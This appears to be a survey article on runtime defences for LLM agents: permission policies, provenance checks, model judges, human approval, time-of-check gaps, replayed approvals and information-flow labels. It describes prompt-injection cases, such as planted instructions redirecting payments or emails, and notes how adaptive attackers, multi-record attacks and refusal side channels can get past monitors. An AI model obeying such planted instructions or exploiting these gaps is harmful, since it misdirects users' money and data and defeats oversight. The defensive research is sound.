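ToolFence uses a separate language model to turn each request into a policy, which is a list of permissions, before the agent reads any outside content. This model receives only the request and tool descriptions that the operator has reviewed, so a malicious email or a third party's tool description cannot influence the policy. Each permission names a tool, its type of effect (such as "financial" or "delete"), how often the agent may use it, and a rule for every argument. An argument may have to match an exact value in the request or come from a particular field in the result of a named tool. The agent can freely choose any argument that isn't sensitive.

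Ordinary code then checks each proposed call c against a permission γ, and runs the call only if four conditions hold:

StageOK(γ) ∧ ToolEffectOK(c, γ) ∧ BindOK(c, γ) ∧ (κ > 0)

The monitor allows a tool call only if the task has reached the right stage, the tool and its effect match the permission, every argument satisfies its rule, and the number of remaining uses, κ, is above zero. Suppose the user authorises one payment of $100 to BillPay, and a planted instruction makes the agent propose paying $100 to Mallory. The monitor refuses because the recipient does not match, even though the tool and the amount do. It would also refuse a second payment to BillPay, because the permission covered only one. The monitor stores tool results as data, so they can supply a value that a permission requires but cannot create a permission.

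The initial list often omits a legitimate step. For example, a user might ask the agent to reply to an email and attach a certain file, and the agent may first have to search a cloud drive for it. When a call isn't on the list, the monitor withholds it, and another isolated model decides whether to add a permission. That model's prompt describes where each argument must come from but leaves out the values. If the model approves, the agent has to propose the call again, and the code checks it like any other.

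Li and colleagues also provide a prompt for a judge that rules on individual calls. The harness compares each argument with the user's request and earlier tool results, and attaches one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning | How the judge should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| user | The value appears word for word in the request | Strong support |
| tool, with the tool's name | The agent copied the value from that tool's result | Support only if the user asked the agent to get that kind of value there |
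| model | The value appears in neither place | A reason to refuse a sensitive argument, unless the request clearly determines the value in some other way |

The harness produces these labels itself, so a hijacked agent cannot just claim that an address came from the user. The judge also receives up to 400 characters of the source text. It should generally allow reads that the task needs, but must refuse any call that changes something if it is unsure about the call.

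Matching text shows where a value occurs, not whether it is right. If a user asks the agent to pay the total of two invoices, the correct sum gets the label "model" because neither invoice contains it. In the Project X example, the manager's address gets the label "tool", and the judge has to infer from the words "my manager" that the directory is a suitable source. A judge that refuses by default when unsure may block the legitimate email.

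The researchers tested ToolFence with four models on four benchmarks. The table gives the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-max. Attack success is the share of attacks that achieved their goal, and utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Benchmark | Where the attack is hidden | Attack success, without and with ToolFence | Utility, without and with ToolFence |
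|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2%, 0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | Tool results and memory | 40.2%, 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1%, 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Several records that the agent reads during a long task | 76.3%, 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

No AgentDojo attack succeeded with the other models either (Llama3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma-3-27B). On a subset of 200 AgentDojo cases, the average time per task rose from 6.31 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, which controls data flows throughout a run, took 81.7 seconds.

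The attacks in AgentLAB succeed more often because they spread their instructions over several records, which makes a harmful action look like a necessary part of the task. The reviewing model may then grant too broad a permission. The code enforces whatever permissions the language models write, so its guarantee depends on the quality of those permissions.

In another test, the researchers collected 285 unauthorised calls and added one restriction at a time. Matching the tool stopped 31, and checking the source of the arguments stopped 23 more. Limits on the stage and the number of uses each stopped another 113, but these were presumably the wrong-stage and repeated calls that the researchers had added to the sample. The remaining five calls got through every restriction. All five came from one task in which someone had deceived the user into giving the attacker's account as that of a "new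 landlord", so the account's provenance was correct.

### Authority carried over from earlier steps

A user asks a scheduling assistant to find free slots in their calendar. The assistant reads the calendar, searches the user's emails for background, infers a conflict and messages a colleague to reschedule. Its standing permissions cover every call, but the user only wanted to know which slots were free. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this as authorisation drift. Its system, RAC, would stop the assistant at the email search.

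RAC starts from a grant, a structured statement of who is acting, which actions and resources they may use, for what purpose and under what conditions. A trusted authorisation system has to supply the grant, because RAC does not interpret the user's words. For each proposed call, RAC proceeds as follows:

1. It reconstructs the relevant facts from trusted records, such as the tool's registered description and the checked arguments. It ignores the model's explanation of the call.
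2. It finds the earlier step that produced the data the call uses, by comparing hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of each output.
3. It loads the authority that remained after that step.
4. It applies eight groups of rules to the call. They cover the earlier step, the origin of each resource, the user's identity, the action, the resources, the purpose, delegation to others, and conditions such as time limits.

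A single violation is enough for refusal. If the call passes, RAC calculates the authority left for later steps. For resources, the calculation is

Res(Bᵢ) = Res(Bᵢ⁻) ∩ Cont(eᵢ)

where Res(Bᵢ⁻) is the set of resources available before step i and Cont(eᵢ) is the set that may be used after it. Because the result is an intersection, authority can stay the same or shrink from one step to the next but never grow. Refused calls leave nothing behind that a later call could cite as authority.

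Zhang and colleagues built a test set of 1,248 workflows, of which 1,008 contain a violation. RAC missed none of the violations, while a check that combined a tool list with a history of permitted resources missed 509. The correct answers come from the same conditions that RAC enforces, so this result mainly confirms that the program implements its specification.

A more informative test used 300 plans written by a language model that had no information about RAC. The researchers kept only the decisions where the facts of the call settled the right answer. RAC refused 207 of the 223 unauthorised calls it reached, or 92.8%. The combined baseline refused 68.8% of those it reached, and neither wrongly refused an authorised call. RAC's misses mostly involved earlier notes or derived data whose trust status the replay had not fully recorded. In a trial with a real file server, RAC stopped nine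 of 29 planned steps and prevented five unsafe file changes.

The median delay was about 0.12 milliseconds per step, not counting permanent storage or remote services. All these tests replayed fixed plans or scenarios, so they don't show how often a live attack would succeed or how many tasks an agent would complete.

The prototype also requires all the verified data that a call uses to come from the same earlier step, which limits ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues note that this blocks a summary of two separately authorised reports. It would probably also block the honest Project X email if the body used data from the mailbox and the recipient's address came from the directory. The email could pass if the grant already contained the manager's address.

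### Learned behaviour and the origin of arguments

Operators often can't write down everything an agent may legitimately do. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) learns the policy from earlier runs, on the assumption that an agent built for one purpose uses its tools in a limited number of ways.

Agent-Sentry requires the model to report, for each argument, which earlier steps supplied the value and whether the model copied, derived or generated it. These reports are declared relations, the weakest kind of provenance evidence. Agent-Sentry therefore checks whether a value reported as copied from a trusted source really appears there, and searches earlier untrusted results for the same value. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these checks reduce the dependence on truthful reports but don't remove it.

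Each call that changes something then goes through up to three layers:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that the call is malicious from 17 features, such as the preceding tools and the share of arguments from untrusted sources. It allows the call below 0.33 and refuses it from 0.66 upwards. A simpler version replaces the classifier with combinations of eleven hand-written tests.
2. If the result falls in between, the software consults a list of recipients, accounts and similar values from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the call if the values are known and come from trusted sources.
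3. A language model judges any remaining call against the user's request, with short excerpts from the untrusted text that supplied its arguments.

Checking where a value came from helps when a list of permitted values can't separate attacks from legitimate calls. In the AgentDojo office tasks, one address belongs to a legitimate recipient in some tasks and is the attacker's target in others. A fixed list that includes the address lets the attack through, and one that excludes it breaks the legitimate tasks. Agent-Sentry detects that the address came from an untrusted result, passes the call to the judge, and blocks it because the user had not asked the agent to email anyone.

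Sequeira and colleagues created a dataset of 5,380 recorded runs from seven agents, including 2,081 successful attacks. They also used 670 runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a similar benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

| Runs used to learn the policy | Runs used for the test | Version | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dataset | Other runs from the new dataset | Classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% |
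| New dataset | Existing benchmarks | Classifier | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| New dataset | Existing benchmarks | Hand-written tests | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Existing benchmarks | Other runs from the existing benchmarks | Hand-written tests | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Existing benchmarks | The same runs | Hand-written tests | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The last row is the result given in the paper's abstract for the existing benchmarks. The researchers chose that setting to match rival systems whose policies drew on full knowledge of the benchmarks, but it doesn't show how the system handles unfamiliar runs. The second and third rows, where the system blocked about 36% and 21% of legitimate runs, are a better guide to a new deployment. One reason for these blocks is that the benchmark users delegate almost everything. When a user says "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill", even the correct account number comes from an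 untrusted file.

These percentages are not comparable with ToolFence's. They come from replays of recorded runs, so a legitimate run counted as a success if the system blocked none of its calls. An attack counted as blocked if the system stopped any call up to and including the malicious one, so a false alarm on an earlier legitimate call also counted. The classifier version delayed each run in the new dataset by under 0.1 seconds on average, because it sent only 3.1% of decisions to the judge, which takes 1.2 seconds per decision.

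### Fixed rules and model judges

Fixed rules are fast, give the same answer every time, and can't be persuaded, but they miss anything that isn't in the facts they check. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the account named in an invoice that an attacker has edited. The account number comes from the source the user chose, so a rule that checks its origin allows the payment. A model judge may flag suspicious wording, but Sequeira and colleagues expect theirs to miss a fake invoice that looks just like a real one.

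Li and colleagues used Llama3.3-70B on Agent Security Bench to compare ToolFence with a judge that examined every call. They also removed parts of ToolFence to see what each contributed.

| Check | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Judge calls per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
| Judge on every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
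| ToolFence without argument rules | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |
| ToolFence without added permissions | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |

The judge prevented almost as many attacks as ToolFence, whose clearest advantage was speed. Removing the rules for arguments raised the attack success rate nearly fivefold, which supports the case against permissions that name only tools. Without a model to add missing permissions, the agent completed fewer tasks than with no defence, so fixed rules alone were safe in this test largely by blocking legitimate work too.

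A judge's quality depends heavily on its prompt. In tests by Sequeira and colleagues, a judge working alone with a carefully tuned prompt allowed 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, close to the results of the full system. With a basic prompt, the same model allowed 82.0% and blocked 75.5%. The researchers note that the tuned figures come from favourable conditions. An operator with different tools and attackers may not reproduce them.

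ProvenanceGuard improves judges by splitting the decision into three questions: whether the tool serves some part of the request, whether the context supports the arguments, and whether the request has another plausible interpretation that would lead to a different action. Across ten models, the share of wrong calls that the judge missed fell from 42.9% to 1.8% on one benchmark and from 32.1% to 17.3% on another. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted successful work less often. These tests concern agents that misunderstand the user, so they provide little evidence about protection against attackers.

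The security tests of ToolFence, RAC, Agent-Sentry and AEGIS did not include attackers who adapted to the defence. Li and colleagues used six standard ways of phrasing an injected instruction, and the AgentLAB attacks had been optimised against a different model and then frozen. Sequeira and colleagues found that Agent-Sentry blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks across three phrasings. This suggests that Agent-Sentry doesn't depend on particular words, but an attacker who knew the system could imitate the pattern of a legitimate run.

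*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* included an adaptive follow-up in its tests with live models. It found that strict permissions can block legitimate variation in arguments. It also points out that if a model never attempts a given injection, a low attack success rate reflects the model's behaviour and not the strength of the check. An operator comparing defences therefore needs to know how often the agent proposed the harmful call, as well as how often the call went through.

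### Human confirmation

A person can resolve cases that neither a rule nor a judge can settle. If a user tells an agent to "handle" their payment requests, the agent could pay them, reject them or just list them, and it can't determine from provenance records which the user meant. She et al. recommend that the agent ask before it acts.

When AEGIS classifies a call as high-risk, it suspends the agent completely and places the call in a queue. A reviewer sees the tool, the full arguments and the reasons for the warning, then allows or blocks the call. The system checks for an answer every two seconds and stops waiting after five minutes. The data the reviewer relied on may change during the wait, so a correct approval can be out of date when the call runs.

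The reviewer also needs specific information. A reviewer may mistake an unfamiliar address in the hijacked Project X email for that of the user's manager, particularly if the reviewer is a security officer who doesn't know the people involved. "The agent took this address from an email by an outside sender" would be much more useful than a general warning about risk. Yuan and colleagues measured attack blocking, false alarms and delay, but did not test how well reviewers decide.

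Frequent permission requests can make people less careful, a problem known as approval fatigue. Li and colleagues cite a March 2026 Anthropic article reporting that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept the vast majority of permission prompts. That is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, because most of the prompts may have been for harmless actions that an attentive user would also have approved. A better test would insert requests known to be harmful and measure whether people approve more of them as the number of prompts increases.

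Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, one of them malicious. The check catches the malicious call but also flags 1.2% of the harmless ones, the rate Yuan and colleagues measured for AEGIS. A person reviewing every flagged call would see about 120 harmless calls and one attack. If they approved every call without looking, they would be right more than 99% of the time but would let the attack through.

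Operators can reduce this burden by asking only when the answer could change the decision. On WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, ProvenanceGuard interrupted 12.8% of the runs that would have succeeded anyway, compared with 30.5% for an ordinary judge. Over 20 such runs, that would mean two or three unnecessary interruptions instead of about six.

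## Does an approval still hold when the call runs?

Any check by a rule, a model or a person relies on the facts at the moment of the decision. Those facts can change while a call waits for a reviewer, as in AEGIS. They can also change without a reviewer, because an agent often spends several seconds planning between looking at something and acting on it. The harness may then run a call that the same check would now refuse. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem.

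The problem is older than AI agents. For example, a privileged program might check that a user may write to a certain file, and then open the file by name. Between the two steps, the user can replace the file with a link to the system's password file, which the program then opens with its own privileges. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the file name is not a stable reference to one file. Programs can avoid the problem by opening the file once and using the same file handle for everything that follows, or by combining the check and the use in a single operation. Browsers have no general equivalent for agents, because a web page keeps changing while the model reasons about a snapshot of it.

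### A price that changes while the agent plans

In one test by Jiang and colleagues, the user tells an agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The times below are illustrative, but the researchers assume that planning one step takes about ten seconds.

| Time | The page | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a price of $500 | Takes a snapshot |
| 6 seconds | The price rises to $700 | The model is still comparing $500 with the limit |
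| 10 seconds | Shows $700 and the same "Buy" button | Clicks "Buy" |

The agent followed the instruction according to its snapshot but actually broke it. Nobody had injected an instruction, and the agent clicked the button it meant to. A trace with only the snapshot and the click would look compliant because it would show a $500 price followed by a purchase.

The paper defines the vulnerability with two conditions:

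s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Here s_c is the state of the page at the check, s_u is its state at the use, and Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. A new advert at the bottom of the page meets only the first condition. The change in ticket price meets both, because "buy at the displayed price" now refers to $700.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites, including eBay and Yahoo Finance. All ten failed every test in which a value such as a price changed or a step such as a one-time password expired. Three agents handled layout changes, such as a pop-up that covers the intended link. They select a button by its identity in the page's code, so the click either reaches that button or fails. The other seven click whatever is at the chosen screen coordinates.

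These failures vary in seriousness. An agent that misses a password deadline has to try again, and an agent could fail the Yahoo Finance test just by reporting a share price that was a few seconds old. The study measures whether a mismatch occurred but doesn't measure how much harm it would cause.

### Changes between two tool calls

A gap also opens when an agent reads something with one tool call and relies on it in a later one, for example by checking a calendar and then booking a meeting. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark for this problem, from the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo. They kept the 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls and judged by hand that 56 of them contain a possible vulnerability, meaning an opportunity for an attack rather than a successful one. They then tried three countermeasures.

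| Countermeasure | How it works | Result on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to encourage a fresh check immediately before each action | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State monitoring | GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, marks risky pairs of tools in advance, and an automaton stops the agent before it completes such a pair | Detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, and 14% in the agent's plans |
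| Fused tools | Software replaces a risky pair with one tool that makes both calls in immediate succession | The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks |

With all three in place, vulnerabilities appeared in 8% of executed trajectories (the sequences of steps the agent carried out), down from 12%. If each task ran once, that is a drop from about eight trajectories to five, which is too small to support a firm conclusion. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the tasks. The monitor detected 14% of vulnerable plans, or about eight of the 55, so the combined figures may count only the vulnerabilities it found.

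Most of the problem therefore remained unsolved. The monitor missed most vulnerable sequences because it used only the tools' descriptions, not the user's request or the agent's plan. Fusing depends on the monitor to find the pairs. It also gives the model no chance to read the first result before the second call, so it is unsuitable for tasks such as reading an invoice and deciding whether to pay it. All the tests used GPT-4o as the main model.

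*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, groups both studies with other cases in which a permission is "checked once and trusted forever". It also describes a flaw in Claude Code, which Anthropic has since fixed. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user answered the dialog asking whether to trust it. This differs from the ticket case, where the price changed after the check.

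### One approval, several executions

An approval can also fail because the harness uses it more than once. Suppose a user confirms a single transfer of $500, and an authorisation service issues a single-use token that permits one payment. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement never arrives. The agent cannot tell whether the money has gone, so it requests the transfer again. The service would reject the old token, but it issues a new one because it has no record that both requests rest on the same confirmation. The second transfer goes through, and the user pays twice.

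Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call this semantic replay. They ran agents built on three model families through 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome. In 39.8% of the 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent call again.

| Cause of the uncertainty | Runs with a repeated proposal |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
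| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

Every run included an uncertain outcome, so these figures do not measure how often agents repeat actions in ordinary use. A retry is also not always a mistake, because the first attempt may have failed.

The token issuer should count how often each approval has led to an execution, because every request for a token passes through it. The agent is less reliable for this because it may lose its record of the first attempt in a crash, or delegate the task to another agent that has no such record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites the replay study to support keeping approvals and execution counts outside the prompt, because restoring a run to an earlier point can remove or repeat part of its history. The payment service cannot keep the count from tokens alone either, because each new token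 looks like a new payment.

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, keeps the count in a ledger that survives crashes:

1. When the user confirms an action, the issuer creates one record for that action and that confirmation, with the permitted number of executions. A repeated request returns the same record. A user who wants a second identical transfer has to confirm again.
2. Before the call, the ledger changes the record from "issued" to "prepared" in one indivisible step. If two workers try at once, only one succeeds.
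3. The harness sends the call with a key derived from the record. If no acknowledgement arrives, it retries with the same key, and the payment service returns the earlier result instead of paying again.
4. The service returns a receipt with the key, and the ledger marks the record as "committed".

Step 3 works only if the service recognises repeated keys, which is called idempotency. Otherwise, a harness recovering from a crash risks either paying twice or not paying at all. When the researchers tested a service that ignored the keys, it produced duplicate effects.

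In 282 test workflows, four existing authorisation systems allowed every repeated action that came with a new token or grant, while CapLease blocked them all. An ordinary server database with the same records also blocked them all, so the protection comes from the stored count rather than the token's design. The ledger added an average of 0.92 milliseconds per action.

CapLease still depends on recognising that two calls mean the same thing. When the researchers gave it equivalent calls in different forms, 13.9% escaped the count. Adding rules for each tool reduced this to 0.9%. The ledger also can't correct a bad initial decision. When the researchers wrongly marked tools that change things as read-only, 97% of the security tests ended in an unsafe action.

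### Binding an approval to an exact act

A log entry that reads "Alice approved" does not identify what she approved. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a code change for Alice to review. The agent's process may hold the credential to merge the change while she reviews it elsewhere, so the merge can go ahead without her approval. The paper therefore proposes a structured approval record, which software compares with the pending action just before that action takes effect.

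Agent frameworks differ in how firmly they tie an approval to the call that was approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested whether someone could change a call's arguments between approval and execution. OpenAI's Agents SDK rejected the changed call. The LangGraph and Agno frameworks executed whatever arguments the saved run contained when it resumed, so anyone who could edit the saved run could replace an approved payment with another. In most of the frameworks, an approval also worked twice if the run went back to an earlier saved state, because the approval had no expiry time or one-time number of its own.

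Das (2026), in *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, proposes a stricter binding. A protected component checks each proposed call and issues an authority that covers:

- the tool and a hash of its exact arguments
- the destination
- the current version numbers of the policy and the list of revoked permissions
- an expiry time, nine seconds after issue in the draft's example
- the one component that may use the authority, and only once

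Just before the tool runs, that component recomputes the hash from the actual arguments, compares every item and uses up the authority, so an approval for a refund of 12.00 cannot cover one of 1,200.00. The draft requires the same protection for every other way of producing the same effect, so an agent can't avoid the check by sending the request from a shell.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Das, an independent inventor, wrote it as an individual draft, and it is not an IETF standard. He intends it to be informational, and it expires on 28 February 2027 unless he updates it. It contains no test results, and he notes that he has patent applications pending on some of the concepts.

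### Re-checking the facts just before the action

Binding the arguments would not have helped the ticket buyer, because the agent made exactly the click it had planned. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a user approves payment of invoice 4711 and the company then blocks the vendor. The invoice number and amount have not changed, so a hash of the arguments still matches. The paper's system, EffectMatch, also ties the approval to the relevant business records, so blocking the vendor cancels the approval. Das's version numbers would catch the change only if the operator treated the block as a policy change or a revocation.

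For browser agents, Jiang and colleagues built a monitor that records changes to the page's content and layout while the model plans. Just before the agent acts, the monitor checks this record and, if it finds a relevant change, cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested it on one agent, running each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent failed in every case without the monitor, even with a warning in its prompt, and in no case with the monitor, which added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

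However, the paper does not report how many tasks the agent completed with the monitor, and the researchers acknowledge that harmless changes such as refreshed adverts can cause unnecessary alerts. A share price that updates every few seconds would probably stop an agent that takes ten seconds to plan. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) examines how well such checks single out the changes that matter. In the ticket example, a fall from $500 to $480 would make the snapshot out of date, but the purchase would still be acceptable.

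A gap of about 0.13 seconds also remained between the monitor's last check and the click. In two series of 1,000 trials, an attacker who tried to change the page within that gap succeeded twice in one series and three times in the other. The researchers' simplified model allows a higher success rate of at most 2.6%. It assumes that planning takes between 10 and 15 seconds, with every duration equally likely, and divides the 0.13-second gap by that 5-second range.

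### Making the check and the action one operation

To close the gap completely, the system that carries out the action has to make the check as part of that action. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept a click together with a precondition, such as the button's identity, and perform the click only if the precondition still holds. A precondition about the page would not catch a price that has changed on the seller's server but not yet on the screen. The ticket buyer would be safer if the agent could send the order with a maximum price of $600 and the server checked the current price against that limit as part of accepting the order.

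Das's draft combines using the authority and making the tool call in one indivisible step. That is feasible for a local database, but Xu and colleagues point out that an authorisation ledger and an outside tool generally can't share a transaction. The harness then has to rely on safeguards in the outside service, such as a price limit or protection against repeated keys. If the service has neither, the operator can only shorten the gap between approval and call.

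## How are data flows controlled while the agent runs?

Information-flow control follows data from the time it enters the run. The harness attaches labels to the data and passes them on to whatever the agent derives from it. When the agent makes a call, the harness needs these labels to check whether, for example, an outsider's email determined the recipient. A hash can't show this, because it only shows whether the call has changed since somebody approved it.

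Two designs from 2025 apply this idea to agents. Microsoft's FIDES tracks labels through an ordinary agent loop. In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, a model writes a complete program for the task before the agent reads any outside data.

### Labels and how they combine

An integrity label marks how much the harness can trust data, and a confidentiality label marks who may read it. In the simplest scheme, data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. A summary of a trusted report and an untrusted web page is therefore untrusted.

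A confidentiality label can also list the permitted readers. Costa and colleagues give an example in which A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Text derived from both documents may go only to people who are allowed to read both:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The symbol ⊔ stands for the join, the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both originals. An integrity label can list the possible writers of a text, and the join of two such labels is the union of their lists. Anyone on either list could have contributed to the combined text and planted an instruction in it.

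Labels that combine in this way form a lattice, an ordering in which some labels cannot be ranked against each other. If the harness tracks both trust and secrecy, trusted public data is the least restricted and untrusted secret data is the most restricted. Trusted secret data and untrusted public data lie between them, and neither is more restricted than the other. Combining these two produces untrusted secret data.

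A join can never make a label less restrictive. A basic design gives every proposed call the join of all the labels in the context, so a single untrusted email makes every later call untrusted. In Costa and colleagues' tests, a basic agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 93.3% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks without policy checks and 20.0% with them.

### How FIDES hides untrusted data

FIDES reduces this loss by keeping untrusted data out of the context where possible. Each tool result goes through these steps:

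1. A wrapper around the tool labels the result. It can label each field separately, so the date of an email may be trusted while the body is not.
2. The harness compares each field's label with the label of the context. If adding the field would make the context's label more restrictive, the harness stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model sees the other fields in full.
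3. The model proposes the next call, using variable names for any values it cannot see.
4. The harness replaces those names with the stored values, which keep their own labels. The call itself takes the label of the context.
5. The harness checks all these labels against the policy and runs the call only if they satisfy it.
6. The new result receives the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool read. The harness then returns to step 2.

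An agent can forward an email this way without reading it, but a model has to read an email to summarise it. The main model can pass the variable to an isolated model, which reads the text but has no tools. The harness then stores the isolated model's answer in a new variable with the appropriate label. Willison (2023) proposed this division in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, calling the model with tools "privileged" and the model that reads untrusted text "quarantined". A planted instruction can still corrupt the isolated model's answer, for example by making it return an empty summary, but the isolated model can't call a tool, and the main model never sees the instruction.

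Sometimes the main model's next step depends on what the data contains. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. In FIDES, the main model can query the isolated model for a yes-or-no answer, and the harness prevents any other output. The label then records the answer's type as well as its origin. Types are ranked by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text.

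An operator can let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence a calendar entry while refusing untrusted free text, because a single bit is too little to hold an instruction. An outsider may still be able to change the answer. The protection also weakens if the main model asks many yes-or-no questions, since twenty answers can distinguish about a million cases.

The main model can also inspect a variable in full. The variable's contents then enter the context, which takes on the more restrictive label, and the policy may block later calls.

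### Two policies applied to the Project X emails

FIDES has two basic policies. The trusted-action policy allows a tool call only if the model generated it in a trusted context and every sensitive argument is trusted. The permitted-readers policy allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

In the Project X example, assume the operator treats the staff directory as trusted and the bodies of incoming emails as untrusted. FIDES stores the emails in variables, and the isolated model writes the summary. The main model finds the manager's address in the directory and proposes to send the summary there. The trusted-action policy allows this because the context and the recipient are both trusted. The body of the outgoing email can remain untrusted because the user wants the incoming emails to shape it. The outsider's instruction may distort the summary, but it can't change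 who receives it.

If the main model reads the emails instead, the outsider's instruction may cause it to propose the hijacked email. The table shows how each policy treats the possible calls.

| Proposed email | Trusted action | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Summary to the manager, with the emails still in variables | Allow | Allow only if the manager may read every summarised email |
| Summary to the manager, after the main model has read the emails | Refuse | Allow only if the manager may read everything in the context |
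| Private email to the outsider, after the main model has read the emails | Refuse | Refuse |

The second row shows a legitimate email that the trusted-action policy blocks. The policy would also block the first email if the agent had taken the manager's address from an email signature, because the recipient would then be untrusted.

The permitted-readers policy can block legitimate emails too. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients. If a colleague sent one of the progress reports only to the user, the manager is not a permitted reader of the summary, so the policy blocks the email the user requested. An operator can avoid this by requiring a call to satisfy either policy instead of both. An agent in a trusted context can then send data to people who are not permitted readers, on the assumption that the user intended it.

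The permitted-readers policy alone doesn't prevent prompt injection. A planted instruction could still make the agent send an unwanted message to anyone allowed to read its contents.

### What explicit secrecy leaves open

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. To test it, take the operations that an agent carried out in one run and apply the same operations to data that differs only in its secrets. The public results must be the same. If g is the combined effect of the operations, and d₁ and d₂ are two versions of the stored data, the condition is:

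If public(d₁) = public(d₂), then public(g(d₁)) = public(g(d₂)).

Explicit secrecy keeps the sequence of operations fixed, so it does not cover information revealed by the agent's choice of sequence. Suppose an agent reads a customer's bank balance and sends the words "Please call us" to an outside address only if the balance is above £10,000. With the sequence fixed, the message is the same whatever the balance, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy. But the recipient still learns that the customer has more than £10,000.

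Side channels such as timing and network packet length are also outside the model. For example, if the agent takes longer to process a longer confidential file, someone who watches when its messages arrive may be able to estimate the file's length.

Refusals can also reveal information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that asks for a protected salary record. The harness refuses, so it returns no data to label. But the agent may infer from the refusal that the record exists and mention this in a later message to an outsider. Label tracking does not connect the two calls. FIDES reports blocked calls to the model so that it can try another approach, and hiding all refusals would make the agent less useful by removing that option.

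Chinaei's system, ARM, adds each refusal to the provenance record and marks the next call as possibly influenced by it. ARM can't detect whether the refusal affected the model, so it can flag harmless calls. ARM stopped the attack in all three scenarios Chinaei tested, but only one involved information from a refusal, so there is little evidence about how well this marking works in practice.

Non-interference, the rule that secrets must not affect anything outsiders can observe, would also cover which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for agents. Once a secret is in the context, it could influence any later choice, so the harness would have to refuse every call that an outsider might observe. An assistant that had read the user's private calendar could not then search the web or book a restaurant.

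Isolation can make non-interference less restrictive. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) present a small programming language for agents and prove a form of non-interference for every program written in it. A program can copy the conversation with the model, let the copy handle a secret, and discard the copy. The original conversation never contains the secret, so the agent can still make public calls. The answer from the copy keeps its secret label, and the program can't use it to decide whether to make a public call. The rule therefore blocks tasks in which a public action must depend on a secret, but it doesn't block everything the agent does after first reading a secret. The theorem does not cover information revealed by whether a run finishes.

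### CaMeL's program written in advance

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The main model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the Project X request, the program might look like this:

```
emails = find_emails("Project X")
manager = look_up_manager()
summary = ask_isolated_model("Summarise progress", emails)
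send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

A special interpreter then runs the program. The outsider's email can affect the summary, but it can't add another call, because the main model has already chosen the calls. Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that this also benefits privacy, because the company that provides the main model never sees the user's emails, and a smaller isolated model could run on the user's own device.

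According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the guarantee holds only if the isolated model cannot control which steps run. Garby and colleagues found a case where this condition failed. A user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the main model wrote a loop that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call. When the researchers ran this program without policy checks, the attack in the file succeeded.

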